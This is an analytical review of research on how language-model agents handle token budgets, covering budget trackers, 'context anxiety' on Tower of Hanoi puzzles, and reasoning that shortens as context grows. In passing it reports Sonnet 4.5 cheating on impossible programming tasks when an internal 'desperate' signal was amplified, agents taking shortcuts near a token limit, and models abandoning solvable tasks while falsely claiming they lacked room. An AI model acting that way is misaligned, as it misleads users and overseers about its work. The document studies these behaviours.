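Showing models the budget improved accuracy in all nine combinations of model and question set, by between 1.0 and 2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 12.6% to 14.6% on BrowseComp, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 12.2% to 14.0%. Some of these gains are within the variation between runs. On the exam questions, for instance, Flash scored 14.7% without the tracker and 17.3% with it, with spreads of 1.1 and 2.3 points. The improvement across all nine combinations is still good evidence that the tracker had an effect.

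Liu and colleagues also tried the tracker on customer-service tasks, in which the agent talks to a simulated shopper, and on 500 programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In these two settings, and in the search tests with a limit of 10, they recorded how many calls the agents used:

| Task and model | Call limit | Success without display | Success with display | Calls used without display | Calls used with display |
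|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 47.8% | 55.5% | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 59.0% | 61.4% | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 59.0% | 63.2% | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Programming, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 | 45.7 |
| Programming, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 | 55.1 |

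The displayed budget had little effect on the number of calls, so most of the improvement must come from how the agents used them. The gain was largest in programming with a limit of 50 calls, where the average run without the display came within four calls of the limit. This is probably because the harness cut off many of those runs before the agent had a working fix, while agents that could see the limit finished in time. Those agents were right to wrap up as the budget ran low. With higher limits, the customer-service and programming agents made slightly more calls when they could see the budget, and nothing in the table suggests that the display made them give up.

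The experiment can't show that the count of remaining budget caused the gains, because the tracker also gives the agent a strategy. In the search tests, the prompt told the agent to send three to five varied queries at once while at least 70% of the budget remained, and a single focused query below 30%. Below 10%, it told the agent to make at most one more cheap call, and to answer "None" if it was still uncertain and had no tool left to use. An agent might have benefited from this advice without seeing any count, or from the count without the advice. Separating the two effects would require another group of agents that received only the count or only the advice.

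A visible budget also helped the search agents less than a harness that kept them working after their first answer. A fuller system called BATS added a planning checklist and a step that checked each proposed answer against the question and the remaining budget. If an answer passed, the system saved it and started a new attempt, and it kept doing this until the budget ran out. A separate step then chose the best answer. With the same limits, BATS got 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions right using Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 14.6% for the tracker alone. It used about 87 searches and cost about $1.10 per question, 11 times as much as the plain agent.

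The research addresses token counts only indirectly. In Liu's experiments, the run really ended when the budget ran out, so it made sense for agents to plan around it. Cognition's agent was shown a countdown to a limit that its harness could move. The two results are compatible if showing a limit helps when the limit is real and causes early wrap-up when it isn't, but Liu's experiments didn't include a harness that continued past its limit.

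The researchers also mention, without giving figures, that models often underestimate how much of a resource they have used. Such a model would tend to run over its budget, whereas Cognition found the opposite error in Sonnet 4.5.

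## A puzzle experiment on models that give up before their token limit

An agent judging whether a task will fit has to compare the tokens it has left with the tokens the remaining work will take. Cognition reported that Sonnet 4.5 misjudged how many tokens it had left. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) examined models' estimates of the tokens needed. The five researchers, all at MIT, presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML and call it the first systematic study of context anxiety. They gave six models a puzzle with a known solution length and looked for runs in which the model wrote that the answer would be too long. Each run was a single reply without tools, so there was no long session and no harness to compact it.

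The puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1 moves. That is 7 moves for 3 disks, 255 for 8 and 4,095 for 12.

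The same method solves the Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks, but more disks require a longer answer. If a model solves the puzzle with 6 disks and declines to try 10, the length of the answer is a plausible reason.

### The 2025 dispute over long solutions

Researchers were already arguing about unfinished Hanoi solutions a year earlier. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The team ran each model 25 times on each puzzle size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, up to about the point of collapse. On larger puzzles they used fewer,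 mostly leaving plenty of their allowance unused. The team took this as a sign of a basic limit in the models' reasoning.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the test instead, citing a replication posted on Twitter in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." A grader that checks for a complete list of moves would mark that answer as a failure, even if the model could have continued correctly.

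Such a model had room to continue. Lawsen estimated that one move takes 10 tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens has space for 6,400 moves, enough for 12 disks. The 8-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment had assumed that models restate the whole list of moves at each step, which would limit them to 6 or 7 disks. When readers objected that models don't do this, Lawsen suggested instead that models stop before the limit because they misjudge how much they can write. This was three months before Cognition coined the term "context anxiety".

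Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, and they got it right very often, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen says there were too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models know the method, but a model can write a well-known program correctly and still make mistakes when it carries out the steps itself. Apple's team found this weakness when they put the solution method in the prompt and accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

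In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made illegal moves long before space ran short. With 8 disks, the first wrong move came around move 40 or 50 of 255. With 10 disks, it typically came within the first 100 or so of 1,023. This is a strong reply, because an answer that stops for length should be correct up to the point where it stops. But the team analysed only replies in the requested format, which included a sequence of moves. This may have excluded replies like the one Lawsen quoted, in which case the early errors would describe only the runs in which a model tried to write out every move.

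*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote shorter, incomplete solutions beyond a certain puzzle size. The paper suggests that the model spends fewer tokens on a task it predicts it can't solve, and also that it foresees the solution won't fit its output limit. A larger token allowance would help only with the second problem. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), researchers set a limit of 30,000 tokens, found that no reply was cut off, and concluded that token limits were not the main cause of failure. Their result rules out interrupted answers but not early stopping, since a model that stops by itself at 2,000 tokens would also never reach the limit.

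### Six models on 270 puzzles

The MIT researchers looked in the models' reasoning for stated reasons for giving up, which the Apple team had not done. They tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and OpenAI's o4 Mini, all released in 2025. They asked the models to give their reasoning and then list every move on its own line, with no commentary in the final answer. The prompt didn't mention a token limit.

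The paper lists 30 problems for each puzzle size from 2 to 12 disks, but according to an appendix, the team left out 9 and 11 disks for lack of resources. This reduced the total from 330 problems to 270. Running six models on each problem produced 1,620 runs, of which 1,585 were usable after errors in the models' interfaces.

The accuracy table includes values of 99%, which no model can score on 30 problems, because 29 correct answers make 97% and 30 make 100%. The team varied the peg labels in five ways and may have pooled more runs for that table, but then the total would exceed 1,620. The accuracy figures are therefore best read as approximate.

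Igbinedion and colleagues divided the failures into anxiety-driven ones, in which the model abandoned the task while claiming that it lacked the resources, and capability-driven ones, in which it tried and got the answer wrong. The last column below gives an estimate of the number of anxiety-driven failures, based on the accuracy table and assuming 270 runs per model.

| Model | Average accuracy | Share of failures that were anxiety-driven | Approximate number |
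|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 68% | 73.4% | 63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 64% | 66.3% | 65 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 66% | 41.6% | 39 |
| o4 Mini | 74% | 19.7% | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 10.7% | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 5.1% | 5 |

How often a model cited length when it failed had little to do with its accuracy on the puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least accurate and almost never cited length, while Sonnet 3.7 was 7 points more accurate and cited length in most of its failures. Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 refused nearly all of the hardest problems.

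Only about 8 of 270 runs by Sonnet 4.5, the model that gave rise to the term "context anxiety", ended in an anxiety-driven failure, against about 63 for the older Sonnet 3.7. A single puzzle doesn't recreate the long sessions in which Cognition saw the model rush. If the MIT team used Anthropic's interface, the automatic token count might even have helped, because it would have shown far more room than any solution needs.

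### What the detector counts

The researchers used a language model to search the reasoning from each run for stated worry. Its instructions, printed in the appendix, were to count remarks that the final answer would be too long or impractical to write out, but not remarks that the puzzle was difficult. The count therefore measures concern about the length of one answer, not about a filling context window.

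The instructions also don't include a check for whether the model gave up. A model could mention that the list is long, write out all 255 moves anyway and get one wrong. If the researchers relied on the judge alone, they would count that run as anxiety-driven. In the other direction, the researchers acknowledge that the detector misses any model that stops early without giving a reason.

According to the appendix, the main results come from a single judge, although the main text describes a panel. The team then repeated the detection with six judges, the same six models that had solved the puzzles, and pairs of judges agreed on 77.9% of labels. The main findings held whether the team used the mean or the median of the six judgements.

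Three people also labelled 50 of the traces. Their agreement with one another was 0.48, and the panel's agreement with their consensus was 0.42, on a scale (Cohen's kappa or a similar measure) where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Both scores are moderate at best, which suggests that even careful readers find it hard to tell whether a passage expresses worry about length.

The panel flagged 21.2% of the traces in which the people saw no worry, and missed 20% of those in which they did. At that rate, the panel would still flag about a fifth of the traces from a model that never mentioned length. Yet only 5.1% of Gemini's failures were counted as anxiety, so either the error rate differs a good deal between models or 50 traces were too few to measure it. Either way, the high shares for Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 are more reliable than the low ones, which could consist largely of false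 alarms.

### Whether the longest answers would have fit

A model that says it is worried about length is mistaken only if the full answer would have fit within its token limit. For the two Claude models, the figures in the researchers' appendix contradict their claim that all the problems were well within the models' limits. Writing a move takes about 13 tokens for most of the models and about 25 for Claude, which splits the same text into more tokens. The table applies those figures to the two largest puzzles.

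| Model | Output limit | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 12 disks (4,095 moves) | Left over at 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 | 64,000 | 26,000 | 102,000 | 38,000 too few |
| DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 60,000 | 13,000 | 53,000 | 7,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65,536 | 13,000 | 53,000 | 12,000 |
| o4 Mini | 128,000 | 13,000 | 53,000 | 75,000 |

A Claude model that wrote "I cannot print all the moves" for 12 disks was right. DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had about 7,000 tokens to spare, and if their reasoning counted toward the same limit, they had to plan the solution within those tokens. Only o4 Mini clearly had plenty of room. The estimate of 25 tokens a move for Claude may be somewhat high, since the accuracy table lists Sonnet 4.5 at 2% on 12 disks, which should be impossible at that rate.

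This weakens the main result without overturning it. Sonnet 3.7 failed all of its 12-disk problems, which made up about 30 of its 86 failures. Even if the detector classified all of those as anxiety-driven, removing them would leave 33 anxiety-driven failures out of 56, or 59%. Those 33 happened on puzzles of 10 disks or fewer, where the answer needed less than half the limit, so Sonnet 3.7 did turn down answers that it had the space to write.

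### The token ratio

The researchers propose that models give up early because they overestimate how many tokens a solution needs. To test this, they divided the number of tokens a model estimated by the number it actually used. They called the result the token ratio, and a ratio above 1 is an overestimate. They winsorized the ratios, replacing the most extreme 1% at each end with the values at those cut-offs, so that a few extreme estimates couldn't dominate the average.

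Models overestimated the length of the answer by about 24% in runs where they stated worry and underestimated it by 19% in the other runs. Igbinedion and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the model expects a long answer, concludes that it won't fit and stops before making a real attempt.

A 24% overestimate is too small to have that effect on most of the puzzles. The 10-disk solution takes DeepSeek R1 about 13,000 tokens, and a 24% overestimate would raise that to about 16,500, far below its limit of 60,000. The model would have to overestimate by a factor of about 4.5 to conclude that the answer wouldn't fit, and by a factor of 18 at 8 disks. A 24% error could change the decision only at 12 disks, where it would turn 53,000 tokens into 66,000. If models decline smaller puzzles for lack of space, they are probably misjudging their limit more than the length of the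 solution. The experiment didn't ask them what they thought their limit was, but Cognition's report was about how models judge their limit.

The estimate also comes too late to explain the decision to quit. After the run, the researchers showed the model its finished answer and asked it to count the tokens. They argue that the estimate reflects how much effort the model perceives, and that perceived effort should drive the decision. But counting the tokens in a text is a different task from forecasting the length of one not yet written, and a model could be good at only one of them.

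Quitting early can itself raise the ratio of estimated to actual tokens. Suppose a model stops an 8-disk solution after 50 moves, or about 650 tokens. When asked for a token count, it may answer 3,315, the count for the full 255-move solution. The ratio is then 5.1, so the model appears to have greatly overestimated the task, even though its estimate for the full solution was exact.

The comparison of ratios also doesn't control for model or puzzle size. Most of the worried runs come from Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 and from the larger puzzles, so the gap between 24% over and 19% under may partly reflect how those models count, or how any model counts a very long list.

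A better test would be to ask the model for the estimate before it starts writing, and to ask how many tokens it thinks it can write. Comparing runs under two task budgets would also work, as long as both left room for the whole answer.

### Accuracy and length of the answers

The researchers used a fixed-effects regression to estimate how much less accurate models were in runs where they stated worry. The regression adjusts for each model's baseline accuracy and for puzzle size, so worry would not look harmful merely because it was more common in weak models or on hard puzzles. Runs with stated worry were 15.3 percentage points less accurate than model and puzzle size alone would predict, with a standard error of 2.6 points.

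The difference between two models can vary with puzzle size, as it does here, but the adjustment assumes it is constant. On average, DeepSeek R1 is 10 points less accurate than o4 Mini. Both models get everything right at 3 disks, while at 8 disks R1 scores 29% and o4 Mini 61%, a difference of 32 points. The regression predicts a difference of about 10 points at 8 disks. If R1 mentions length more often on the puzzles that are hardest for it, the regression will attribute some of the remaining 22 points to worry. Using a separate baseline for each model at each size would avoid this, though many of those groups would contain only successes or only failures.

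Even with perfect baselines, the result would only be a correlation between stated worry and wrong answers. A model might lose track of the disks, fail to recover, and then write that the list is too long to finish. The worry would then be a by-product of the failure, or an excuse common in the model's training text. Some of the correlation also holds by definition, because a run that gives up can't be correct.

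Among the 1,007 correct answers in the analysis, those with stated worry were about 2,300 tokens longer, or 54% above a baseline of about 4,300. The researchers interpret this as worry making the models less efficient. But the extra length could also explain the detected worry, because a longer chain of reasoning gives the detector more sentences in which it might find a mention of length.

The team repeated the study on a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid with blocked cells. Again, runs in which the model stated worry were less accurate. But among correct answers, those with stated worry were shorter, the opposite of the Hanoi result. The appendix nevertheless describes the two sets of findings as mirroring each other. It also treats the shorter answers as truncated, which can't be right because they are correct and complete.

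The grid task is also a poor test of worry about length. The researchers estimate that the largest grid, 12 by 12, needs about 7,000 tokens of output, assuming the model redraws the whole grid after every move. But their prompt asks for only one line per step, such as "Move UP", so the solution is 24 lines long. A model has little reason to worry about writing 24 short lines, so the detector's hits on this task may be remarks about long reasoning, or false alarms.

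### Training on traces without stated worry

The fine-tuning experiment comes closest to a test of cause, because the researchers changed the model's tendency to express worry and measured its accuracy. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples. The team collected Hanoi solutions from GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, and from stronger models. They kept only the correct solutions in which the judge found no worry. They then trained GPT-OSS-20B on the reasoning in those solutions but not on the final lists of moves, so that it would learn the way of working and not the answers.

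The training examples had even numbers of disks, and the tests used 3, 5 and 7 disks. A control model was trained the same way on the same amount of data, but its examples were correct solutions of any kind, including those with expressions of worry. Both models also tried the grid task, which neither had seen in training. The researchers report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct answers out of 30.

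| Task | Before training | Trained on worry-free solutions | Trained on all correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 23 | 25 | 14 |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid, 5 by 5 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Grid, 7 by 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Grid, 9 by 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Stated worry did become less common. The detected rate fell from 0.05 to 0.02 at 3 disks, from 0.28 to 0.12 at 5 disks and from 0.63 to 0.34 at 7 disks. The researchers claim a reduction of over 50%, which holds at 3 disks (60%) and 5 disks (57%) but not at 7 (46%). Averaged over the three sizes, the rate fell by exactly 50%.

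Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi barely changed. The rise from 3.3% to 6.7% at 7 disks is one more solved puzzle in 30, and the gain at 5 disks is two puzzles, differences that chance could easily produce. The 7-disk result is the most informative because worry was common there before training and its detected rate fell by 29 points. If worry had been keeping the model from solving those puzzles, it should have solved many more of them after training. Instead the trained model kept reasoning, sometimes for as many as 38,000 tokens, and still got the answer wrong. The researchers describe this as a shift toward genuine capability limits. It also means that most of the abandoned 7-disk puzzles were too hard for this model anyway, whereas the conference summary of *Lost in Context* describes models that often have the right skills but give up too early.

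The control had a larger effect. Training on all correct solutions cut the score at 5 disks from 23 to 14, while training on the worry-free set raised it to 25. The gap of 11 between the two trained models is unlikely to be chance, so the choice of examples clearly mattered. But removing solutions that express worry probably also removes many solutions by particular models, as well as long and rambling ones. A small model may learn better from short, orderly reasoning whether or not the longer examples mention length.

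On the 5 by 5 grid, the model trained on worry-free solutions went from 1 correct answer to 9, the largest gain in the experiment. The control reached 7, so most of the improvement came from practice on correct Hanoi reasoning rather than from filtering out worry.

### Signals inside a model

The MIT detector uses only the text a model writes, but Anthropic's researchers have also studied a model's internal activity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity on those stories. They averaged the activity for each emotion to get a signal that they could measure in other text or strengthen artificially. In a long Claude Code session, the signal for "desperate" rose and the one for "happy" fell as the model noted that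 it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. Such signals can change what the model does, though the researchers stress that they don't imply it feels anything. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, Sonnet 4.5 cheated in about 5% of runs when the team suppressed the "desperate" signal and in about 70% when they strengthened it. This cheating somewhat resembles the shortcuts Cognition saw near the token limit. But the team didn't test whether the signal makes a model stop early, and their evidence on token budgets is a single transcript, in which the model went on to write that it would continue with the remaining tasks.

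## Experiments in which longer context shortens reasoning

The MIT study could detect that a model had given up only if the model wrote down a reason. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (April 2026) avoided this limitation in *Reasoning Shift* by giving reasoning models the same problem with and without other text in the prompt and comparing how much the models wrote before answering. With other text present, the models usually reasoned for far fewer tokens, although the prompts mentioned no token limit and there was plenty of room to continue.

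### One problem in four settings

The baseline prompt contained only the problem and a short instruction. The long-input prompt put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, introduced as old data, before the problem. The researchers chose Shakespeare because the plays are easy to recognise as irrelevant to a maths problem, so a model does not need to reason about them. In the multi-turn setting, the problem came in the second turn of a chat, after an unrelated task. The subtask setting paired the problem with another one and asked for both answers in one reply.

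The problems came from IMOAnswerBench, a set of olympiad mathematics problems with short answers. Every model could write up to 80,000 reasoning tokens in every setting. Only Kimi K2 Thinking ever reached this limit, in fewer than 2% of its runs, and the researchers excluded those runs. In all the remaining runs, the model ended its reasoning itself.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, after Shakespeare | Change | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare |
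|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | −51% | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43% | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32% | 72.7% | 67.0% |

Pairing problems also lowered accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview solved 82.8% of the problems alone, 68.3% when they came first in a pair and 65.8% when they came second. Kimi K2 Thinking was an exception in the multi-turn setting, where the earlier exchange did not shorten its reasoning.

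The effect persisted when the researchers replaced Shakespeare with less obviously foreign text, lemmas and proofs from olympiad mathematics. gpt-oss-120b wrote 11,055 reasoning tokens and Qwen3.5-27B wrote 15,465, slightly fewer than after the plays. Accuracy was about the same as with Shakespeare. The lemmas weren't chosen to help with the problems, so the experiment didn't test the effect of text that a model needs.

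On 1,055 programming tasks, an unrelated earlier exchange shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning more than a long input did. The model averaged 22,837 reasoning tokens on a task alone, 17,429 after a long input and 6,222 after an unrelated exchange, with accuracy of 87%, 85% and 81% respectively. The amount of text therefore can't be the only influence. An earlier exchange may also show the model what a finished reply looks like, which could lead it to finish sooner, but the researchers didn't test this.

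### Where the reasoning gets shorter

A reasoning model usually reaches a possible answer early, then spends most of its tokens checking it or solving the problem again by another method. To see which part shrank, the researchers located the first candidate answer in each trace on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems. Subtracting that position from the total length gives the tokens written afterwards:

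| Model | Setting | Tokens up to the first candidate answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Problem alone | 797 | 2,624 |
| Qwen3-32B | Long input | 698 | 1,677 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Problem alone | 574 | 4,115 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Long input | 516 | 2,029 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Problem alone | 656 | 1,273 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Long input | 638 | 589 |

At least 90% of the reduction in each model came after the first candidate answer. The models took about as long to reach that answer as before, then did much less checking. Labels on the individual steps of Qwen3-32B's traces are consistent with this. After a step that stated a final answer, the model ended its reasoning 57% of the time when it had only the problem and 68% of the time after a long input.

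Less checking isn't always harmful. On problems that models mostly get right, Qwen3.5-27B generated seven times as many tokens after its first candidate answer as before it, and some of those were surely unnecessary. On the harder olympiad problems, however, the shorter traces came with lower accuracy.

### The resampling test

Comparing average lengths leaves several explanations open. A model might find a quicker method after reading Shakespeare, misread the problem, or skip a step near the beginning, and any of these would shorten the trace. The researchers therefore ran a second test that begins just before the end of a trace:

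1. Take finished traces that a model wrote in the long-input and multi-turn settings.
2. Delete the last 64 tokens of each, so that the reasoning breaks off shortly before its end.
3. Place the unfinished trace after the same problem, with no inserted text, with 128 tokens of it or with 16,000.
4. Let the model write 64 more tokens and record whether the reasoning ends within them.

| Inserted text | Traces that ended | Traces with "wait" | Traces with "alternatively" | Traces with "but" |
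|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 11% | 17% | 46% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 11% | 38% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 5% | 20% |

The problem and the reasoning up to the cut are identical in all three rows. Only the inserted text differs, so it must account for the rise from 21% to 46%. The test also measures stopping directly, whereas average length reflects everything the model did before stopping. Words that typically introduce a recheck of an answer became rarer as the inserted text grew, so the models that continued were also less likely to question their work.

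Every one of these traces originally ended within the deleted 64 tokens, yet fewer than half ended there again, even with 16,000 tokens of inserted text. Models choose their words partly at random, so a trace that stopped at one point could easily have continued. The test doesn't measure how long it would have continued, since a trace still running after 64 tokens might stop at the next sentence.

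Results for two other models were less uniform. Qwen3.5-27B ended 11.0% of its long-input traces when the long text was present and 3.1% when the researchers removed it. Gemma 4 31B ended 16.1% either way, though an earlier chat exchange roughly doubled that figure to 32.9%. Long input still shortened Gemma's traces by more than a third on the same problems, so the text probably influenced the model earlier, such as at points where it could have begun another check.

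### More text, more confidence

The researchers also interrupted Qwen3-32B's reasoning traces partway through and had it rate its confidence in the partial solution. It nearly always chose one of the top two ratings, so they compared how often it chose the highest. For traces written after a long input, it did so 41.2% of the time when it rated them with only the problem in context and 85.4% of the time when 16,000 tokens of unrelated text came first. When the researchers cut the traces in half, the shares were 16.8% and 36.8%.

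The model thus reported more confidence in identical reasoning when irrelevant text preceded it. This suggests that it stopped earlier because it was more confident in its answer and so checked it less. Concern about running out of room would not explain the higher confidence. However, stated confidence is only a self-report, and the researchers do not explain how the inserted text produces the change inside the model.

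The traces also contained no signs that the plays had confused the model. Qwen3-32B mentioned the plays in only a handful of its 500 traces, mostly to dismiss them. One trace briefly raised the possibility that a maths problem came from *Coriolanus*, then returned to the maths.

### Forcing the model to check again

The researchers tested whether shorter checking explained all of the lost accuracy, in which case making the models check again should restore it. They took olympiad traces written after a long input, added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again" and let the models continue, with the long text either kept in the prompt or removed.

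| Model | Long input | Long input, forced check | Long text removed, forced check | Problem alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Gemma recovered most of its lost accuracy only after the Shakespeare text was removed. The same instruction to check raised accuracy by 1.3 points with the text in the prompt and by 4.8 points without it, so the inserted text made checking less effective as well as less frequent. Qwen recovered only 1.5 of its 6.7 lost points. Its traces were still about 9,000 tokens shorter than when it was given only the problem, so one reminder may not have been enough, or the reasoning may already have gone wrong before the check.

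Other work makes the second possibility plausible. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve everything they needed and the input was well within their limits. Prompting a model to recite the relevant evidence before solving the problem reduced the loss. This kind of context rot can make an answer worse whether or not the model stops early.

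### Prompting and fine-tuning

Prompting for maximum effort did little to stop the shortening. The researchers used a prompt written for DeepSeek V4 that calls for exhaustive reasoning with no shortcuts. It lengthened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by about 14% both with and without the long input, so the model still wrote 51% less with the Shakespeare text than without it. Its accuracy with the long input was 61.8%, down from 64.0% with the ordinary prompt. In the same setting, Gemma's accuracy rose by 3.9 points and Qwen3.5-27B's by 2.7, but Qwen's traces became slightly shorter, so its gain can't have come from longer reasoning.

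Cognition had more success with reminders placed at the end of the prompt, but it was trying to make an agent finish its tasks. That is easier to state as an instruction than how many times to check an answer. In Rodionov's long-input prompts, the problem and the instruction already came after the filler, so distance from the instruction can't explain the failure.

Fine-tuning restored the length of the reasoning but not its accuracy. The researchers started from an early reasoning version of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained it further on a tenth of its original reasoning examples, with up to 16,000 tokens of unrelated text or chat added to some of them. These are its results on MATH-500:

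| Setting | Tokens before | Accuracy before | Tokens after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 2,671 | 94.5% | 2,869 | 96.1% |
| 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare | 1,908 | 91.4% | 2,806 | 93.8% |
| 32,000 tokens of unrelated chat | 1,611 | 89.1% | 2,606 | 89.8% |

The trained model kept nearly its full reasoning length even with twice as much inserted text as it had seen in training. But after the unrelated chat it was 6.3 points less accurate than on the problem alone, a slightly larger gap than before training. Like the model that the MIT team fine-tuned, it learned to reason for longer but not to use the extra tokens well.

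Olmo's developers released versions from several stages of training, which gives a clue to where the shortening comes from. The instruction-following version wrote more when the prompt contained other text, with its output rising from 925 tokens to 1,162 after a long input, while all three reasoning versions wrote less. The shortening therefore seems to arise when a model learns to reason at length, perhaps because most of the problems it trains on appear without other text.

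### What this implies for a long agent session

The example session passes 64,000 tokens at step 15, when a 200,000-token window is still two-thirds empty. It starts with 20,000 tokens, already more than the 16,000 that more than doubled the rate of endings in the resampling test. If the effect carries over to agents, they could start checking their work less while still far from any limit. The transcript might not mention tokens, and the only sign might be that the agent accepted a bug fix after one test run instead of two.

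Some of the behavior Cognition saw late in Sonnet 4.5's sessions, such as settling quickly on a fix, could have this cause, but Cognition's trial of the larger window suggests that the model's estimate of its remaining space also mattered. Both causes could affect the same session.

These experiments differ greatly from agent sessions. The filler was artificial, each model solved one or two self-contained problems, and none of them used tools. An agent's history consists mostly of its own work, much of which it still needs. An agent may also follow its reasoning with a tool call, so a shorter reasoning trace doesn't necessarily mean a shorter session. Rodionov and colleagues leave agents to future work.

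Extra text can also lengthen reasoning when the model has to work through it or mistakes it for part of the problem. *Oolong* (2025), a benchmark that requires combining information from across a long input, found that Gemini 3 Pro generally reasoned for longer as the input grew. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), adding irrelevant details to simple counting questions made reasoning traces longer, and DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five such details. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that misleading passages raised token use and lowered accuracy. In an agent's history, a stale log file that looks relevant might lengthen its reasoning, while pages of finished work that it can safely ignore might lead it to check less.

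Longer traces weren't better in these studies. Among *Oolong* inputs of equal length, Gemini 3 Pro's longer traces were less often correct, perhaps because the model writes more on inputs that are harder for it. An evaluator therefore can't judge a trace's quality by its length. The resampling test avoids this problem by comparing continuations of the same trace.

### Changes that averages hide

Average accuracy can stay almost level while accuracy on individual questions changes a great deal, because gains on some questions offset most of the losses on others. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks and collected 20 answers to each question with the filler and 20 without. GPT-5.5's average accuracy moved by no more than 0.9 points on any benchmark. On the graduate-level science questions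 of GPQA, its average rose by 0.6 points, but its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 12.2 points after a correction for chance. On the same benchmark, Mistral Large 3 lost 3.0 points on average and 53.2 points on its worst-affected tenth.

By the same logic, the small changes in some of Rodionov's averages may conceal larger changes on individual tasks. On the programming tasks, gpt-oss-120b reasoned for a third fewer tokens after a long input, and its accuracy fell only from 89% to 88%. The missing reasoning may have been unnecessary, or the model may have failed some tasks it would otherwise have solved and solved others it would otherwise have failed. In the second case, the average would understate the harm to users who needed the failed programs.

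Zhang and colleagues turned reasoning off, or to its lowest setting, for their main results, so those results don't show whether longer context shortens it. Raising GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort sharply reduced the swings on individual questions, although some large drops remained even at high effort. Without reasoning, most of the new errors on the worst-affected questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, were calculation slips, and high effort largely eliminated those. Checking is a good way to catch such slips, but Rodionov's models did less of it when the prompt grew. A long history might therefore cause more mistakes while making an agent less likely to look for them, though neither team tested the combination.

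Developers would find it hard to predict which steps are at risk. Across models, the changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of 0.00, so knowing which questions one model did worse on didn't help predict which ones another would. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens of filler had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. An agent may fail late in a real session at a step it handles reliably in a short test, and testing that step with a little filler would give almost no warning.

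## Search agents that stop long before the window is full

Rodionov and colleagues added unrelated text to their prompts, whereas Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied agents whose context filled up with their own searches. In longer runs, the agents more often gave up or submitted wrong answers that they doubted, long before they had filled the context window. The researchers call both outcomes inconclusive search failures.

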